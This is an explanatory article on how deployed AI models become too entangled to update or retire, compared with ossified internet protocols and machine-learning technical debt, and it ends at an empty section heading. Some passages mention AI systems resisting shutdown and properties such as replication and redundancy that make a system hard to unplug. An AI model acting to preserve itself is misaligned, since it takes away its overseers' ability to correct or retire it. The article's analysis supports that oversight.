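# Ossification of deployed AI systems: when a model becomes too entangled to update or retire

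## What it means for a deployed AI system to become frozen

Ossification is the process by which a system becomes too expensive or risky to change because other things have come to depend on it. The term comes from network engineering, where it describes internet protocols that engineers can no longer alter in practice. AI models may also ossify when they become widely used. A model's dependents are the programs, people and organisations that changing or removing it would disrupt. If a model has enough dependents, the company running it may hesitate to change it even after finding a serious fault. The fault of most concern is misaligned behaviour, which arises from the model's own learned tendencies and departs from what its developers or users intend.

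Commercial models have so far had short service lives. *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*, a help page from Claude's maker, Anthropic, gives about a year as the usual time between a model's release and the notice of its withdrawal. Whether anything is becoming frozen despite this turnover depends on what "frozen" means.

### How a model reaches its users

A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, and a trained model is essentially a very large file of them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its examples. Programmers do not write the resulting behaviour as code, so when a model behaves badly there is usually no line to correct. The developer has to train the weights further or add safeguards around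 the model, such as new instructions or a filter on its outputs.

Pre-training gives a model its broad knowledge and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a narrower set of examples. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so developers keep large models up to date by fine-tuning them further and connecting them to databases of recent facts, without repeating the pre-training.

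Most people use AI models through larger systems. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat interface, web access and other components. Other companies build their own products on models that a provider hosts, and their software sends requests to those models through an interface called an API. A shopper using a retailer's chatbot may therefore depend on a model whose developer has never heard of the retailer. Some developers instead publish their models' weights. Anyone can keep and run a copy of such an open-weight model, so its developer cannot recall it.

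A company that builds on an API has to specify a model, and it can usually choose a snapshot, which is a fixed version. According to *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic never updates the weights or configuration behind an existing model name, and it gives any new version a new name. Other names can be switched from one model to another. In OpenAI's API, "chat-latest" refers to whatever model ChatGPT's paying users currently have, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records a switch on 24 November 2026. Even with a fixed snapshot, Anthropic warns that changes to the systems around the weights, such as safety classifiers and the code that routes requests, occasionally cause small differences in a model's behaviour.

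### Updating, rolling back and retiring

"Updating" a model can mean several things. The provider may keep the model's name but replace the weights behind it. It may also keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. OpenAI's *Model release notes* describe a system prompt change made in January 2026 to make one of its models more conversational.

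If an update goes wrong, the provider can roll the service back to the earlier version. This removes the faults that the update introduced but brings back any that the earlier version already had.

A provider deprecates a model by announcing that the model will be withdrawn, usually with a date and a recommended replacement. The model still runs until its retirement, when the provider stops serving it and, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, "Requests to retired models fail." OpenAI calls this "shutdown". Between the two dates, customers are supposed to migrate, or move, their applications to another model.

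Retiring a commercial AI model is harder on its users than retiring ordinary software. A programmer who relies on an old code library can keep using a copy for years. Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires* that nobody can do this with a retired commercial model, because the weights are on the provider's computers. Customers also lose their own fine-tuned versions, which at OpenAI follow the base model's shutdown schedule. However, OpenAI may sell some developers dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models for the long term, so a retired model could in principle return.

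Providers also have an ongoing reason to retire models. Anthropic says it retires them to free capacity for new ones. Anyone who wants an old model frozen is therefore asking the provider to keep using capacity to run it.

### The gap between being able to change a model and doing so

A deployed model has ossified to the extent that the consequences of changing it deter the provider from changes it would otherwise make. If the model runs on the provider's own computers, changing it remains technically easy, because the provider can replace the file or stop answering requests at any time. But change becomes harder in practice as more people and software depend on the model, because each change breaks more software, forces more retesting and upsets more people. Some of these consequences reach the provider as complaints, lost business or legal trouble.

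How frozen a system is depends on the reason for changing it. Drawbacks that rule out a cosmetic improvement may matter little in an emergency. OpenAI's deprecation policy, for example, sets minimum notice periods but allows a faster timeline when safety or compliance concerns call for one. The decision is harder when the provider has reason to suspect a fault but cannot yet show how much harm it does, while the drawbacks of a sudden change are obvious.

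Ossification is easy to confuse with customer lock-in. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) describes one form of lock-in, in which what a company learns by adapting a model to its product does not fully carry over to a rival provider's model, so the company has to recalibrate if it switches.

Lock-in makes it hard for customers to leave a provider, but the provider can still change or retire the model. It may even have more freedom than before to do so, since customers who cannot easily leave must accept its decisions. Ossification makes it hard for the provider itself to change or retire the model. Lock-in can occur without ossification. In the migrations that Kim studied, only 8 per cent of applications moved to a different provider, although the provider had just withdrawn the model they were using.

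An ossified model is also different from a model that resists being switched off. Much writing on AI safety concerns the second kind, because a system pursuing almost any task will often do better at it if it is still running, which gives it an incentive to prevent its own shutdown. *Can't we just unplug it?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, focuses on the mechanics of shutdown instead of such motives. It lists dependence as one of six properties that make a system hard to unplug, along with others such as speed, built-in redundancy and the capacity to replicate. Removing a system that other valuable things depend on damages them, which makes removal less attractive and gives the people who value those things a reason to oppose it. This can happen to a system with no goals of its own, such as a payroll program. The post also notes that developers competing for market share have a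 clear incentive to encourage dependence, so ordinary commerce is enough to produce it.

### Weights, behaviour and role

Three things can freeze, and a hypothetical example helps distinguish them. A group of hospitals installs a triage assistant in its emergency departments. The assistant reads a nurse's notes on each arriving patient, gives an urgency score from 1 (immediate) to 5, and adds a short reason. It runs on one snapshot of a commercial model, which the hospitals access through an API.

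Suppose the regulator approved the assistant only with that snapshot, after the hospitals had checked its scores against thousands of past cases. A newer model might score patients better, but switching to it would require new checks and a new approval. When the provider announces the snapshot's retirement, the hospitals plead for an extension. In this case the **weights** have frozen, meaning that this exact model must stay. Any fault in the weights stays too, though the hospitals may be able to catch some of its effects with a filter or a human check if the approval allows one.

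Now suppose the approval is flexible and the hospitals do move to a successor. By this time the bed-management software searches the assistant's written reasons for particular phrases. Nurses have learned that a 3 for chest pain means "nearly a 2", and managers have set night staffing by the usual number of 2s. So the hospitals instruct the new model to score as the old one did, and accept it only once the two models' scores match on nearly every case. The system's **behaviour** is then frozen, even though its weights have changed. This can preserve a fault through any number of replacements. If the old model underrated infections in elderly patients, the acceptance test will count a successor's correct ratings as errors because they don't match the old scores.

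A mild, voluntary form of freezing already exists. Anthropic suggests that people who miss a retired model have Claude review the conversations they valued most and write itself instructions based on them. Change is still the default, and OpenAI's *API Overview* tells developers to expect behaviour to differ between snapshots.

Lastly, the **role** can freeze. Suppose the hospitals could change models in a weekend and would not mind different scores, but they have dropped the paper protocol, let the senior triage nurses go and hired staff who have never sorted a waiting room unaided. They could use any competent model, but they could not work without one. Replacing the model would still fix a fault peculiar to it, but not a fault that all the available models share. Nor would it help if the hospitals discovered that they should not have handed over this decision at all.

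When a model's weights are frozen, its behaviour is largely frozen too, but its role can freeze while the weights and behaviour keep changing. Evidence about one of the three is therefore weak evidence about another. A long list of retired models shows that providers can still replace weights, but not whether the successors had to imitate their predecessors or whether anyone could have managed without a model. In Kim's study of code changes in public software projects, an estimated 82 per cent of migrations came after the old model's shutdown date, and most of those that named a destination went to another model from the same provider. This hints that a role can outlast the model that filled it. But Kim searched for migrations, so a project that gave up on AI would not appear in the data, and the study cannot show how often a role ends when its model does.

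### Collingridge's dilemma of control

The idea that control may come too late is older than today's AI. David Collingridge gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

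Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 its design and use were easy to change, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Once those were obvious, change was difficult. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains his argument that this happens because technologies become intertwined, so changing one means changing many. Collingridge called this entrenchment. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, puts more weight on people, describing how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct control. The triage assistant has both kinds of dependent, the bed-management software and the managers who have based their rotas on its scores.

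Collingridge's answer to the dilemma was to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought it hopeless to try to predict the harms of new technologies better. A decision is corrigible in his sense when a mistake would do little damage and people could discover it and undo the damage quickly and cheaply. (AI safety researchers use "corrigible" differently, for a system that does not resist correction by its operators.) He held that choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open amount to the same rule. Genus and Stirling list the warning signs of an inflexible technology that Collingridge drew from cases such as nuclear power and the US space shuttle: long lead times, large units, high capital costs and reliance on specialised infrastructure.

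Leading AI models only partly fit that list. Training one takes a great deal of capital and specialised hardware, but moving a simple application to another model took a median of only six added lines of code in Kim's sample. Any inflexibility is more likely to come from what surrounds the model.

Croy accepts that correctability matters but questions how anyone could decide how much to spend on it. Flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted, and the right amount to spend depends on how likely and how serious the mistakes will be, which Collingridge said nobody can know early on. The mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy also thinks the dilemma is too stark, since most technologies fall somewhere between total ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. For example, the effects of an electric car in 1990 were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908. Croy proposes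 the more modest rule that some of the options under development should always be correctable.

For the triage assistant, the objection applies more strongly to some precautions than to others. The hospitals know that their provider will retire the snapshot, probably within a few years, so money spent on being able to change models will almost certainly prove useful, whatever faults are found. But keeping nurses in practice at sorting patients without any model is worth the expense only if the hospitals one day have to switch the assistant off without a replacement, and they know as little about whether that will happen as Collingridge supposed.

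## How internet protocols became hard to change

When a provider announces that it will retire a model, customers can appeal to that one company. No single company controls an internet protocol, which is a published set of rules by which computers exchange messages. Opening a web page involves several protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) carries packets of data to the right address, the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts the packets in order and resends lost ones, and Transport Layer Security (TLS) encrypts their contents. A standards body, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), publishes the specifications, but it cannot make anyone follow them, and many companies write and run the software.

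### How a flexible protocol becomes rigid

The designers of these protocols expected to have to change them, so they built in extension points, places in a message where later versions can put new values. TCP, for example, sets aside part of each packet's header (the control information in front of the data) for "options". A computer that receives an option it does not recognise should ignore it. Two computers with updated software can then use a new feature while the others carry on as before.

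This works if only the two endpoints read the header. But much traffic also passes through middleboxes, network devices such as firewalls that inspect or alter it on the way. Companies and internet providers install them to block attacks, speed up popular applications or share scarce addresses among customers.

Suppose a header field may hold any of 256 values, but for ten years all software has used only two. Sullivan writes in *Why TLS 1.3 isn't in browsers yet*, a post on the blog of the web-services company Cloudflare, that developers of network devices may not understand every protocol, so they often test against the traffic they see. A device that accepts only the two familiar values will pass such a test and work for years without complaints. When the protocol's designers introduce a third value, the device drops packets that contain it, even though they follow the specification. Users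 find that a website has stopped loading since they updated their browser, and they blame the browser. The browser's developers then turn the feature off, the protocol's designers look for a way to avoid that field, and the field continues to hold only the same two values.

A small number of faulty devices can be enough to block a change to a protocol. TCP Fast Open, a feature that shortens the start of a connection, needed nearly every network path to accept it. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021; RFC 9170), a review for the Internet Architecture Board, notes that engineers could not deploy the feature even though very few paths rejected it. In other cases, designers work around the part that is hard to change. Adding new record types to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, would have taken years of coordination, so the designers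 of a scheme against forged email put their data in an existing text record.

### What happened to unfamiliar TCP options

By 2010 engineers had long since given up on using IP's options, and a team working on new TCP features wanted to know whether TCP had also become impractical to extend. *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* (Honda, Nishida and colleagues, 2011) describes the tool they wrote to find out. It sent specially made packets from ordinary computers to a server on a network without middleboxes. The server sent back a copy of the headers it had received, so the team could see what had changed on the way. Between September 2010 and April 2011, the team and volunteers ran the tool on 142 networks in 24 countries, including home broadband, mobile, public Wi-Fi and office networks.

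In one test, the packet that opens a connection carried an option that no known middlebox supported. The team tried it on three ports, which are numbers that indicate a connection's type of service. Middleboxes removed the option on 14 per cent of paths on port 80 (unencrypted web pages), 6 per cent on port 443 (encrypted ones) and 4 per cent on port 34343, which has no assigned use. None of the paths dropped the packet itself because of the option. This failure is mild because the two computers can carry on with ordinary TCP.

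The results were worse when the client acknowledged data that the middlebox had never seen, as might happen if one connection ran over Wi-Fi and a mobile network at once. About a quarter of the paths interfered. Multipath TCP splits connections in this way, so its designers had to number the data separately on each route and add a second set of numbers for putting it back in order. Overall, middleboxes on at least 25 per cent of paths did something to TCP beyond basic firewalling.

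Honda and colleagues concluded that engineers could still extend TCP if the two computers agreed on a new feature when they connected and could work without it if a middlebox removed the option. The percentages are rough because most volunteers came from the IETF, related research projects and the team's own laboratories, and 41 of the 142 networks were in Japan. The difference between ports is more reliable because nearly the same networks were tested on each port. Interference was most common with ordinary web traffic, where companies had the most reason to install devices that act on the details of TCP.

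Some of these devices would also be harder to fix than others. Of the 20 paths that removed the option on port 80, 16 ran through proxies, which end the user's connection and open their own connection to the server. A simple update might let a new option through the other devices, but a proxy's developers would have to implement the new feature in the proxy.

### How TLS 1.3 came to resemble TLS 1.2

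TLS had a simple way of introducing new versions. A browser sent the number of the newest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the newest version they both supported. For historical reasons, TLS 1.0 was numbered 3.1 and TLS 1.2 was numbered 3.3, so if a browser sent 3.3, a server that supported only TLS 1.0 was supposed to answer 3.1.

When browsers began to offer TLS 1.2, some servers disconnected instead of answering with an older version. This fault affected too many websites for browser makers to cut them off, so most browsers retried with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0, the predecessor of TLS. This kept the websites working but made the browser less safe, because an attacker on the network could fake a few failures and push a connection down to the oldest version, even if both sides supported a newer one.

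In October 2014 Bodo Möller published POODLE, an attack that reveals data encrypted with SSL 3.0. Browser makers removed SSL 3.0 immediately, which broke only the few sites that supported nothing newer. Sullivan asks what would have happened if the flaw had been in TLS 1.0. Even in 2017, switching off TLS 1.0 in browsers would have locked out around 10 per cent of users.

TLS 1.3 was the largest revision in the protocol's history, and its designers gave it the version number 3.4. They assumed that owners had fixed their faulty servers by then, but in many measurements more than 3 per cent of servers still disconnected when they received the new number. The designers therefore left the old version field at 3.3 and put the real version number in a new extension, which most servers handled correctly.

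Chrome and Firefox then tried the new protocol on some of their users in February 2017, and far more connections failed than the developers had expected. This time the main cause was middleboxes, some of which required fields that TLS 1.3 had dropped as obsolete. In *Update on TLS 1.3 Middlebox Issues*, a message to the IETF's TLS group that October, Rescorla (2017) put the extra failures at about 3.4 per cent for Chrome, 1.5 per cent for Firefox and very little for Facebook, though each company used a different method on different users. He wrote that browsers could go back to retrying with TLS 1.2, or the designers could adapt TLS 1.3 to the middleboxes.

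They chose to adapt it. TLS 1.3 regained the discarded fields, now without any function, and its opening messages came to look like those of an older version resuming an earlier session. Sullivan gives the share of connections that succeeded before and after the change:

| Trial | TLS 1.2 | TLS 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome, original design | 98.3% | 92.3% |
| Firefox, original design | 97.8% | 96.1% |
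| Chrome, disguised as TLS 1.2 | 98.6% | 98.8% |
| Firefox, disguised as TLS 1.2 | 98.42% | 98.37% |

Once TLS 1.3 connections looked like TLS 1.2 connections, Chrome turned the new protocol on for everyone in version 65 and Firefox did so in version 60. The share of Cloudflare's connections using TLS 1.3 rose from 0.06 per cent in December 2017 to between 5 and 6 per cent a few months later.

The designers got the new cryptography they wanted, since Rescorla describes the adaptations as superficial. But users waited more than a year for it after Cloudflare's servers were ready, and the old version field probably can't be made usable again.

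### How engineers keep protocols changeable

Thomson and Pauly conclude from cases like these that an extension point remains usable only if people keep using it. Email software regularly receives unfamiliar header fields and has to ignore them to work at all, so new header fields cause little trouble. TLS, by contrast, lets a browser name the website it wants, and its designers allowed for several types of name, but they only ever standardised one, and engineers have now given up on adding another. The evidence for this conclusion is a collection of examples, including one that counts against it. New versions of SNMP, a protocol for managing network equipment, probably spread without difficulty because the original specification had a clear, simple instruction to discard messages with an unknown version number.

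When software has no real new value to send, it can send a fake one, a technique called GREASE after the idea that an unused joint rusts shut. *Applying Generate Random Extensions And Sustain Extensibility (GREASE) to TLS Extensibility* (Benjamin, 2020) reserves sets of numbers that will never have a meaning in TLS. A browser picks some at random and adds them to the list of features it offers. A correctly written server ignores them, while a faulty one fails at once, so its developers find the mistake before it has spread. Scattering the numbers and picking them at random is meant to discourage developers from writing a special exception for them. But Benjamin advises against changing their position in the list with every connection, because an automatic retry might then succeed and hide the fault.

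GREASE only works where one side offers a list and the other side chooses from it, so it could not have protected the old TLS version field. It also targets servers, while middleboxes caused the worst problems with TLS 1.3. And it may miss a device that ignores most unknown numbers but fails on a particular one. Some printers could not handle TLS 1.3 because it used extension number 40, which their software already used for an unrelated experiment.

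Encryption deals with middleboxes more directly. QUIC, a newer protocol that does much the same job as TCP, encrypts most of its control information as well as the data. A middlebox cannot come to depend on a field it cannot read, and QUIC detects any attempt to alter one. QUIC's designers published a short list of features that will stay the same in every version, so developers know what they can rely on. However, encryption does not help with faults in the endpoints, which Thomson and Pauly say are more often to blame.

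Engineers can also make an extension point usable again after it has ossified. Some DNS servers could not handle an extension called EDNS, and for years other software worked around them. In 2019 the makers of that software removed the workaround on an agreed "flag day". This took enormous coordination and made a small number of outdated servers, and the websites that relied on them, unreachable for most users.

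The workaround followed the robustness principle, "be conservative in what you send, and liberal in what you accept". The principle goes back to an early specification of IP, written in the knowledge that readers might interpret it differently. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, argue that tolerating other people's mistakes does harm in the long run. If existing software accepts a faulty message, the developer responsible has no reason to correct the fault, and new software has to accept the message too. For example, some widely used servers cut off any browser whose opening TLS message ended with an empty extension. Browser developers had to order the extensions to avoid this, although the specification allowed any order.

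Thomson and Schinazi recommend fixing the faulty software or updating the specification instead. They admit that this is only possible where people can still update the software, and some devices never receive updates.

### Why IPv6 has taken so long

The slow spread of IPv6, the newest version of IP, has other causes. The previous version, IPv4, has room for about 4 billion addresses. Engineers had solved a similar shortage before, on a network that was tiny by later standards. Huston (2026), in *IPv6*, recalls that the original protocol of the ARPAnet, the internet's forerunner, allowed only 256 nodes, and that engineers replaced it.

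*The IPv6 transition* (2024), from APNIC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in the Asia-Pacific region, describes what happened the second time. In 1990 a forecast for the IETF predicted that one class of IPv4 addresses would run out by 1994. By 1994 the IETF had settled on IPv6, which has vastly more addresses, and it published a full specification in December 1998. According to Huston's *Whatever happened to IPv6?* (2025), nobody in the early 1990s could imagine the change taking more than five years.

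A computer with only an IPv6 address cannot communicate directly with one that has only an IPv4 address, so anyone who adopted IPv6 had to keep running IPv4 as well. They got little in return, because IPv6 was no faster or more secure, and its main benefit was to prevent a future shortage of addresses. Application developers had no reason to support IPv6 until computers did, computer makers had none until internet providers did, and internet providers had none until there were applications and computers to use it.

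Meanwhile, network address translation (NAT) relieved the shortage by allowing many devices to share one IPv4 address. A provider can install it without waiting for anyone else. The central pool of IPv4 addresses ran out in early 2011, but the internet kept growing. By late 2024 it connected an estimated 20 billion devices through about 3 billion IPv4 addresses.

Middleboxes also hindered IPv6 to some extent. Early users often had to wrap their IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones, and firewalls that did not recognise the result discarded it. Two of the wrapping methods, 6to4 and Teredo, failed 20 to 30 per cent and about 40 per cent of the time respectively. These failures hurt IPv6's reputation, but they can't be the main reason for its slow adoption, which continued after providers began to carry IPv6 directly. The share of users with IPv6 rose from 0.5 per cent in 2012 to 17.4 per cent at the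 start of 2018.

*18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026) reports that the share of Google's users who reach it over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 per cent. National figures range from 73 per cent in France to 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt. APNIC's measurement was 42 per cent in April 2026. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) attributes the gap mainly to APNIC's weighting of each country by its estimated number of internet users, and suggests treating the two figures as the ends of a likely range.

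Both figures count users, and the share of traffic may be lower. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objects that IPv6 makes up only about 10 per cent of traffic at a large Seattle exchange, a site where networks connect to each other. But traffic at exchanges probably understates IPv6's share. Jordi Palet points out in a comment on APNIC's post that the biggest content companies have adopted IPv6 and deliver much of their material from computers near the user, so a video may cross an exchange once and then reach many viewers.

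In 2024 APNIC projected that IPv6 would reach full adoption in late 2045, by extending the trend since 2020 in a straight line without modelling anyone's decisions. According to APNIC's 2026 post, the delay doesn't show a failure, because companies that had invested in IPv4 naturally wanted to make the most of it, while newcomers such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio started with IPv6. These choices may have made sense for each company, but they also explain how replacing one protocol can take half a century.

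### Which parts of the comparison hold for AI

The clearest difference between internet protocols and commercial AI models is ownership. A model's provider can make all its users switch by a set date by announcing the model's retirement, without the agreement from thousands of other companies that the designers of IPv6 needed. Open-weight models are closer to protocols in this respect.

The browser maker is the AI provider's closest counterpart in this history. Google could have turned on TLS 1.3 for every Chrome user in early 2017, but held back because the original design failed on 7.7 per cent of connections in the trial, compared with 1.7 per cent for TLS 1.2. Breaking a product for a few per cent of users can therefore be enough to deter a company from a change it has full power to make.

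But waiting did little harm in that case, since TLS 1.2 was still reasonably secure. When POODLE made SSL 3.0 dangerous, browser makers removed it at once and accepted that some websites would break. This supports the view that companies will act in an emergency, although few people still needed SSL 3.0. Browser makers never had to face a similar flaw in TLS 1.0, which would have been a better test of what happens when many users still depend on a dangerous system.

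AI models are harder to change than protocols because a provider specifies the format of requests and responses, but not what the model will answer. When a middlebox drops a valid packet, engineers can use the specification to show that the device is at fault. In the triage example, nobody could show that the bed-management software was at fault for searching for a particular phrase, because no document lists the phrases that the model may use. Thomson and Schinazi warn that if a specification isn't updated, the quirks of existing software often take its place. A model's existing behaviour is the only detailed standard from the start, and software comes to depend on it in ways that the provider never promised to preserve.

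AI providers warn developers that behaviour will differ between versions. Experience with TLS suggests that a written warning does little by itself, because servers were supposed to tolerate new version numbers and many did not.

The rule about disuse applies well to AI models. Frequent retirements give a model's dependents regular practice at moving to a new model, and software that cannot cope with a change soon breaks. But this practice prepares them only for the kinds of change it involves. Thomson and Pauly caution that even a heavily used extension point can become unreliable if its values vary only within a narrow range. Similarly, hospitals that move every year from one model to a similar one learn how to replace a model, but not how to manage without one.

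The technical remedies are harder to apply to AI models. GREASE causes almost no disruption because a correctly written server ignores the fake values, but a model's answer has no part that every reader is supposed to ignore, so planned variation in an AI service has to take another form. Encryption hides QUIC's control information from devices along the route, but a provider cannot hide a model's answers from the people and programs that depend on the model, since they are the intended recipients.

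TLS 1.3 succeeded by looking like the older version on the network while working differently underneath. An AI provider can replace a model in a similar way if the people who depend on it need only a certain output format, such as an urgency score from 1 to 5. This won't work if the scores themselves are wrong and the hospitals insist on getting the same ones.

A workaround can remove the urgency of a proper repair. Network address translation (NAT) let many devices share one IPv4 address, which reduced the pressure to adopt IPv6. A filter that catches most of a misaligned model's bad answers might similarly reduce the pressure to replace the model. And if a corrected model is no better at customers' everyday tasks, they have as little reason to switch as early internet providers had to adopt IPv6. The AI provider can still force them to switch by retiring the old model, but it will then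 be responsible for whatever breaks.

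## How software comes to depend on a model's exact behaviour

No document specifies what an AI model will answer, so developers who build on one fit their software to the behaviour they observe. Engineers at Google described the results of this in 2015, when few products used language models.

### Technical debt in machine learning

Programmers call the later work that a shortcut creates "technical debt". In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) argued that machine learning adds its own kinds of technical debt, which are hard to notice because they lie in the connections between systems.

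One cause is entanglement, which *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* sums up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model estimates house prices from floor area and number of bedrooms. Large houses tend to have more bedrooms, so both inputs help predict a high price, and training divides the weight between them. If someone corrects errors in the floor areas and retrains the model, the weight on bedrooms changes too. Estimates then shift even for houses whose recorded floor area was already right. By the same reasoning, further training to correct one behaviour of a language model may alter others.

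A correction cascade starts with a quick fix. Suppose a courier company's model predicts delivery times well in the city but ten minutes too short in the suburbs. The suburban depot trains a second model that learns to add ten minutes to the first one's predictions. If head office later repairs the first model, the suburban predictions become ten minutes too long. Other teams may build further corrections on top, until improving any single part makes the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock".

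An undeclared consumer is a system that uses a model's outputs without the model's maintainers knowing. A courier company might log its model's predictions, and someone in accounts might write a script that reads the log to forecast overtime. The maintainers can't test a new version against a script they have never heard of, or warn its author.

Sculley and colleagues suggest restricting access to a model's outputs, which is easiest when one company runs everything. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that each organisation in an AI supply chain can usually see and control only the components it manages. The triage model's provider knows that the hospitals are customers, but not that their bed-management software searches the assistant's written reasons. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, add that an update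 to a model may break products further down the chain, and that the companies there may be unable to undo its effects without changing supplier.

Feedback loops make a new version's effects hard to predict before its release. A bookshop's recommendation model influences what customers buy, and the next version learns from those purchases, so a book that the first version never showed will look unpopular in the second version's training data. Two systems can also affect each other through the outside world, as when rival investment firms' models react to each other's trades. As an illustration, Hopkins and colleagues describe a loop in which people publish articles written by a language model and its developer collects them as training data for the next version. Some of the old model's behaviour could persist this way after its retirement, though the researchers did not measure the loop.

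### Hyrum's law

Programmers had met a problem in ordinary software similar to the one Sculley and colleagues described in machine learning. Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who worked on widely shared code, noticed that even simple changes to it caused failures in distant systems. *Software Engineering at Google* states the resulting rule, Hyrum's law, that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

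One example is a "set", a container that holds items in no promised order. If a program prints the items in the same order every time, other programs come to rely on that order. Some programming languages now shuffle the order to prevent this. But some programmers then used the shuffling as a source of random numbers, so removing it would break their programs.

The law is a rule of thumb, with no exact number of users at which it starts to apply. In practice, anyone who changes a popular system must allow for the work of finding and repairing what breaks. The Google engineers observe that people tend to put off a change that takes too much effort. The delay makes the eventual change harder, because hidden assumptions build up, fewer people have experience of upgrading, and the jump between versions grows. Some teams find one upgrade so painful that they decide never to do another.

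Software can depend on many of a language model's observable behaviours, including its tone, the length of its answers, what it refuses and how long it takes. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* contains an example. These models reason in text before they answer, and the reasoning counts towards a maximum length that the developer can set. With Claude Fable 5.1, an instruction such as "answer directly without deliberating" usually prevented the reasoning, so a low maximum left enough room for the answer. Fable 5.2 reasons despite the instruction unless the developer chooses a low effort setting. If it reaches the maximum before it starts the answer, a program that worked with Fable 5.1 gets no text back.

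### Prompts fitted to one model

A prompt is the text that a developer or user gives a model to work from. According to *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), developers usually write prompts by trial and error. They start with a short version, look for bad answers and add instructions to prevent them. The finished prompt suits the model that gave those answers.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptBridge*, measured how well such prompts work on other models. They used an automated search to find a good prompt for each model on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and then exchanged the prompts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, an older open-weight model from Meta, were:

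| Model answering | With the prompt tuned for Llama | With the prompt tuned for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79.47% | 68.70% |
| GPT-5 | 96.95% | 99.39% |

Each model did best with its own prompt. Wang and colleagues, who were also presenting a tool for converting prompts, treat the loss from using another model's prompt as a barrier to changing models. But a company that moved from Llama to GPT-5 and kept its old prompt would still have improved from 79.47 to 96.95 per cent. GPT-5's own prompt would have added another 2.44 points, but missing that gain is little reason to stay with Llama. The mismatch matters more for a company that moves to a cheaper, weaker model.

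Other experiments give mixed results. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) describes a test of 11 models on a language-reasoning task, using prompts tuned for one another. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.4 per cent compared with each model's ordinary prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which used chess puzzles, transferring prompts between models helped in 31 of 49 cases, hurt in 16 and made no difference in two. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on a new model to know whether it will still work.

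Some instructions exist only to compensate for an old model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* makes this point about harnesses, the code that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Developers build harnesses on assumptions about what the model cannot do alone, and Anthropic advises retesting those assumptions as models improve. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* describes the advice to repeat instructions as outdated, since a simple description of each tool is now enough.

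Workarounds can remain in code for a long time. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt in LLM Software* (Selvanayagam, Ghaleb and Abdellatif, 2026) studied comments in which programmers admit to a shortcut, such as "HACK: No official tokenizer available for Claude 3". In 159 public projects that use or support language models, programmers had removed about half of all such comments, but only 4.2 per cent of those that were the first in their file, the same share as in ordinary software. These figures are rough because software picked out the comments, and 44 per cent of a sample that the researchers read were false alarms. Many of the real ones concerned software libraries rather than a model's behaviour. However, *PromptDebt* (2025), a similar study, found that the most common shortcuts specific to language models were in the design of prompts.

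### Formats and cut-off scores

A model's answer often goes first to a parser, a program that extracts the parts other software needs. A hospital's parser might look for the word "Urgency" followed by a colon and a digit. If the model wrote "Urgency level: 2" instead, a person would understand it just as well, but the parser would find nothing.

Formatting is also the part of a prompt that transfers least well. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* (2026) reports that instructions about meaning carry over reliably between models, while those that enforce a data structure or a provider's own formatting need adapting. Developers used to control the format of Claude's answers by writing the first few characters, such as an opening bracket, and letting the model continue. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Fable 5 rejects such requests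 with an error. The developer can at least see from the error what to fix, whereas a parser that misreads a new layout may pass a wrong value to the next program without raising an error.

Cut-off scores can fail without any visible sign. Suppose a bank's model rates how likely each payment is to be fraudulent, and its ratings are all 0.1 too high. The bank's staff learn from experience to check payments that score above 0.8. An update then corrects the ratings, so a payment that used to score 0.85 now scores 0.75 and nobody checks it. The bank catches less fraud even though the model has become more accurate. Sculley and colleagues warn of this effect when one model takes its input from another, and suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old signal until someone has checked the new one. A snapshot protects an AI provider's customers in the same way. It also has the drawbacks that Sculley and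 colleagues mention, because the copy goes out of date and someone has to maintain several versions.

### Fine-tuned models and stored embeddings

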